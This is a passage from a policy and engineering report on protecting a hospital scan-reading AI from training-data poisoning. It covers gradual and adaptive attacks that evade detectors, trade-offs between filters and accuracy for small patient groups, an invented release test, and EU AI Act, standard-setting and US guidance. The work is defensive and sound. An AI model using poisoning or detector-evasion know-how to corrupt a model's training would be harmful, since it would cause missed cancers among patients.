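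These attackers knew everything about the detector, and the team did not test the attacks on a working plant. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) had earlier found the same kind of detector resilient to all ten attacks they tried on data from the plant. The later result is another reason to distrust a defence tested against only a few attacks.

If a gradual poisoning attack changes the scan reader's model a little every year, each version may look almost the same as the one before. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the oldest one that still works acceptably, as well as with the previous one.

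Medical models can go out of date too, although the effect varies. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. The model's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than one who survived (0.5 is no better than guessing). When one hospital changed how many BNP tests (blood tests used to diagnose heart failure) it carried out, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Upgrading a different blood test at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift in the data. *The impact of updated imaging software* found that new software made two breast cancer models perform better and a third perform worse.

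Subasri and colleagues found that retraining when the data shifted significantly improved performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. Training on data from all seven hospitals also raised the AUROC by 0.04 for both academic and community hospitals, which gives an idea of what a developer might lose by excluding hospitals to reduce the risk of poisoning. These results come from patient records, so the figures may not apply to scans.

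A calculation shows how long freezing a model might be worthwhile. Suppose a frozen scan reader handles 100,000 scans a year and loses 0.3 percentage points of accuracy each year. It makes 300 additional errors in the first year, 600 in the second and 900 in the third. If retraining carries a 2% yearly chance of a successful attack as harmful as 28,000 errors, the expected harm equals 560 errors a year. Skipping the first update would then be better than retraining, because 300 is less than 560, but skipping the second would not. A frozen model also keeps any poison learned before the freeze.

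A reasonable compromise is to freeze the model between releases and let a person decide when to retrain it. *Artificial Intelligence in Photodynamic Therapy*, which covers AI in a light-activated drug treatment, recommends separating monitoring a model from releasing a new version. It warns against automatic retraining without version control, because an update may correct one error but make results worse for another group.

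### A release test

Before each yearly release, the developer can apply the NIST advice to measure accuracy, fairness and robustness together:

1. Train each candidate on the year's data as they stand, and measure how many cancers it finds overall and in each group of patients.
2. Add test poison to a copy of the data, retrain each candidate, and repeat the measurements. At least one of the attacks should be adaptive.
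3. Repeat every training run, since results can vary by chance.
4. Compare the candidates with one another and with earlier versions, using limits set in advance.

Testing three training methods with no added poison and under each of three attacks takes 36 runs if the developer runs each combination three times. The table gives invented results. The attack targets the worst-served group, which makes up 5% of patients and has about 50 cancers a year.

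| Candidate | Cancers found overall | Found in worst-served group | Found in that group under attack | Scans passed to radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.0% | 84% | 30% | None |
| Filter that deletes flagged scans | 89.5% | 74% | 72% | None |
| Filter with human review | 90.0% | 83% | 62% | None |
| Same, with abstention when versions disagree | 90.0% | 84% | 78% | 3% |

The filter that deletes flagged scans lowers the overall share of cancers found by only half a percentage point compared with the undefended model. In the worst-served group, it misses five more cancers in a year without an attack and finds 21 more in a year with one. It therefore reduces missed cancers in that group only if the yearly chance of an attack is above about 19%. With human review, the filter misses 0.5 more cancers in a year without an attack and finds 16 more in a year with one, so the threshold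 falls to about 3%. Adding abstention removes the loss of accuracy in this example, but radiologists have to read 3,000 more scans a year, so the hospitals can't rely on this option if radiologists don't have the time.

The figures for small groups will be uncertain. If the tool finds 90% of cancers in a group, measuring that rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 860 cancer cases. It would take 17 years to see that many in the worst-served group. The developer could collect older cases from other hospitals, but would have to check that they are free of poison and still resemble current cases. Without these extra cases, the release report should give the range of uncertainty, so that readers don't conclude that a group is unharmed when there are too few cases to tell.

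A fixed test set lets the developer compare versions over several years, but it can become too narrow. *Artificial Intelligence in Photodynamic Therapy* calls for separate results for relevant centres and subgroups, while *Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord* acknowledges that its fixed test set contained only healthy people and six types of image. The scan reader's developer could keep the old test cases and add new ones each year, reporting the two sets separately. The hospital staff who supply training data should not be able to alter either set, or an insider could hide an attack by changing the test too.

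The new version can then run beside the old one without affecting patients, a practice called shadow testing. In one month, the hospitals would process about 8,300 scans, including 83 with cancer, of which only about four would be from the worst-served group. A month would be long enough to reveal a general fault or a problem with one hospital's scanners, but too short to show that the new version was safe for that group.

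## What laws and standards require

In the European Union, the developer of the scan reader will be accountable to regulators for the defence it chooses. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places some of its strictest requirements on developers of high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of its purpose, such as ranking job applicants. Three articles of the Act are relevant to data poisoning, and a filter that helps a developer comply with one can make it harder to comply with another.

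### Duties that can conflict

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pretrained components.

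It is not entirely clear whether Article 15 covers insiders. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which may not describe a technician whose job includes labelling scans. But its sentence on data poisoning has no such restriction, and a developer who ignored insiders would overlook the people best placed to attack the scan reader.

Article 10 requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and act to prevent them. The data must also suit the places where people will use the system. A developer who excludes small hospitals to reduce the risk of poisoning may therefore have to find data on similar patients elsewhere. The Act allows developers to meet the requirement by combining datasets.

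| Duty | How a filter can help | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Prevents errors that an attacker would cause | Causes errors when there is no attack |
| Cybersecurity | Removes poison before training | May give false confidence if tested only on known attacks |
| Data free of errors | Removes false labels | May remove correct labels that look wrong |
| Representative data | Removes false examples of a group | May remove genuine examples of a small group |

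In the invented release test, the filter that deletes flagged scans protected the worst-served group well under attack. When there was no attack, however, the filter reduced the share of that group's cancers that the model found by ten percentage points. The developer could cite the protection as evidence of compliance with Article 15, but the drop in detection suggests a bias that Article 10 requires the developer to address.

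Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to settling such conflicts. Developers must consider how the Act's requirements interact, and must reduce risks while "achieving an appropriate balance" in the measures they use to meet those requirements. The remaining risk must be acceptable, and developers must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. But the article doesn't specify how many additional missed cancers in a small group would be acceptable in return for protection against an attack, or who decides. In practice the developer decides first, and an outside assessor or a regulator may disagree.

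A developer can strike a balance in how it meets the requirements, but it must still meet all of them. However, Article 15 doesn't require a filter. Access control helps prevent poisoning, comparing versions helps detect it, and rollback is a way to respond. A developer can therefore reduce the conflict with Article 10 by relying more on measures that delete no data.

Checking whether a filter harms a group can raise a legal problem. To find out whether it has removed one ethnic group's scans, the developer needs to know patients' ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lets developers use sensitive data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They must not give anyone else access to the data, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias, if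 not sooner. This could make yearly testing harder, because a test set with ethnicity labels is most useful if the developer can keep it for several years.

### When the duties apply

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, also postponed these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the first delay is 16 months and the second is 12.

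The later date would apply to the scan reader if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it usually does for diagnostic software. The requirements for it may also change before then. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where a product's own safety law gives at least equal protection, and it can limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 in those cases. Cars and aircraft are covered separately, by sector laws that will include their own versions of the requirements.

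Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on digital products, will also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This doesn't help the scan reader, because the Act excludes medical devices. Where the Act applies, the developer must still meet the requirements on accuracy and representative data, which are the ones a filter is most likely to put at risk.

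### Standards that are still unfinished

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a developer follows one, regulators assume that the system meets the corresponding requirements, which is called a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

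The standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, says that the Commission requested them in May 2023 from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Omnibus gives the delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

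The unfinished standards include most of those that matter for poisoning. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed separate drafts on risk management, cybersecurity, bias and dataset quality. The project for the accuracy standard began only on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project listing from the German standards institute, DIN. DIN gives the same date for the robustness standard. That is 16 months before the first group of systems has to comply, although CEN and CENELEC have reorganised this series of standards and some of the work may be older.

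CEN and CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has a section on measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, and another on testing resistance to it. The draft accepts that developers cannot eliminate every risk and that some techniques are not mature enough for every kind of system. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a developer can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft does not change the requirements on data governance and fundamental rights, so developers could not use a passed poisoning test to justify a filter that removed too many of one group's scans.

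CEN and CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Under the draft, they should also consider the state of the art, defined as generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. Researchers have tested many of the defences described earlier on only a few datasets, so a developer could probably decline to use such a defence without falling below the state of the art.

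Both drafts date from May 2026 and could still change. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a standard can skip its formal vote if the responses to a public consultation are positive. The committee would then address comments in the next version. The first version might therefore include a poisoning test that ignores small groups, even if a critic had pointed this out.

Outsiders also struggle to follow how these standards are developed. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. The Commission plans guidelines on some of the requirements, including part of Article 9, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). But that part concerns how developers can combine the Act's risk management with procedures under other EU laws, so the guidelines may not cover how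 to balance a filter's benefits against its harms.

### Guidance in the United States

American guidance on poisoning is mostly voluntary. As described earlier, NIST leaves organisations to decide which attributes matter most for each use. In May 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. It recommends recording where data come from, checking that files have not changed, digitally signing revisions and controlling access.

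These measures delete little or no legitimate data unless a developer rejects all unsigned data. The guidance also recommends looking for anomalies and removing suspicious data before training, but it doesn't limit how much legitimate data a developer may lose. It discusses statistical bias as a separate risk. A developer who followed the advice on anomalies without also checking for bias could repeat EPIC's error with blond men in CelebA.

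The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has more influence over a product such as the scan reader. Its guidance is not binding, but it describes what the agency expects to see when manufacturers ask permission to sell a device. Draft guidance from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats to consider and recommends reporting how well a device works for different groups of patients. The agency weighs a device's benefits against its risks for the intended use, and sets no general limit on how much a defence may reduce accuracy.

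The FDA also has a procedure that suits regularly updated systems. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, their risks and how the manufacturer will test them. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The scan reader's plan could cover yearly retraining and specify the filter, the test attacks and the largest loss allowed in any group. If the developer then relaxed these limits after a disappointing result, it would be going outside the plan.

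### Recording the reasons for a choice

Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires a system's technical documentation to record "any possible trade-off" in the technical solutions the developer used to meet the Act's requirements. The documentation must also describe how the developer cleaned the data, and the annex gives outlier detection as an example. It must cover the origin of the data, the cybersecurity measures and the accuracy for particular groups, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

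The annex doesn't prescribe how to justify a trade-off. The table shows what a useful record might contain, based on the invented release test and invented limits.

| What to record | Example for the scan reader |
|---|---|
| Attack considered | An insider adds false scans aimed at the worst-served group |
| Limits set before testing | No group loses more than three percentage points without an attack, and the tool finds at least 60% of cancers in each group under attack |
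| Options that failed | No defence found 30% under attack, and the filter that deletes flagged scans lost ten points without one |
| Option chosen | The filter with human review, which lost one point without an attack and found 62% under attack |
| Stronger option rejected | Abstention would raise 62% to 78% but take radiologists another 250 hours a year |
| Effect on the data | Scans flagged, restored and deleted, by hospital and patient group |
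| Main uncertainty | The worst-served group has only about 50 cancers a year |
| Reasons to reconsider | More radiologists become available, or a new attack gets past the filter |

The entry on the rejected option is the most important, because without it an assessor would not know that the choice existed. The assessor might reasonably ask whether finding another 16% of a group's cancers during an attack justifies 250 hours. The entry on deleted scans would show that a filter had removed most of one hospital's scans, even if overall accuracy hardly changed.

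It also matters when the limits are set, because a developer who sets them after the tests can choose numbers that the preferred option already meets. Writing everything down carries some risk, since the filter's exact threshold could help an attacker. But the technical documentation is for regulators and assessors, so the developer can leave the threshold out of the instructions that every hospital receives.

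### Fixed limits or case-by-case judgement

Regulators could replace some of this judgement with fixed limits, for example by requiring that test attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, or that no group loses more than three percentage points of accuracy. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* favours judgement instead. It proposes interpreting the Act through proportionality, precaution and the safety-regulation principle ALARP, under which developers reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Their obligations would depend on how severe and how uncertain the risk is. NIST's advice and the draft standard on risk management also let the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable.

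The earlier example with 50,000 images gives this view some support. The strictest filter removed about 350 clean images for each additional poisoned one. A fixed limit on attack success could force a developer to accept that loss, even for a system that few people would want to attack. Under ALARP, the developer could stop at the looser threshold and spend the money on access control. But ALARP works best when the organisation that reduces the risk also bears the burden of doing so. If the losses fall on a small group of patients, a measure may seem a small burden to the developer and still be unreasonable for those patients.

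None of these three sources proposes a fixed limit for poisoning, but there is a good case for one. Developers who choose their own limits have a commercial reason to choose lenient ones, and under the AI Act most developers of stand-alone systems assess their own compliance. Hospitals also can't easily compare two products if one developer accepts a ten-point loss in a small group and the other accepts two. A fixed limit would give that group minimum protection that the developer could not trade for better average accuracy.

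It is hard to check whether a system meets the limit, because the worst-served group has too few cancers a year for a precise measurement. Comparing two models on the same scans is more precise, but may still not be enough. Suppose the filtered model misses five cancers that the unfiltered one finds, and they agree on the rest. If the two were equally good, one of them would still find all five by chance about one time in 16. A regulator who set a strict limit for every group would therefore also have to require enough test cases, perhaps pooled from several countries.

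Regulators could standardise the tests more easily than the results. They could require every scan reader to be tested against the same attacks, at the same poison fractions, with results reported for the same groups, while leaving the acceptable loss to case-by-case judgement. Hospitals could then compare products, and regulators could see which limits are achievable before making any compulsory. Article 15 already requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't require them to cover poisoning.
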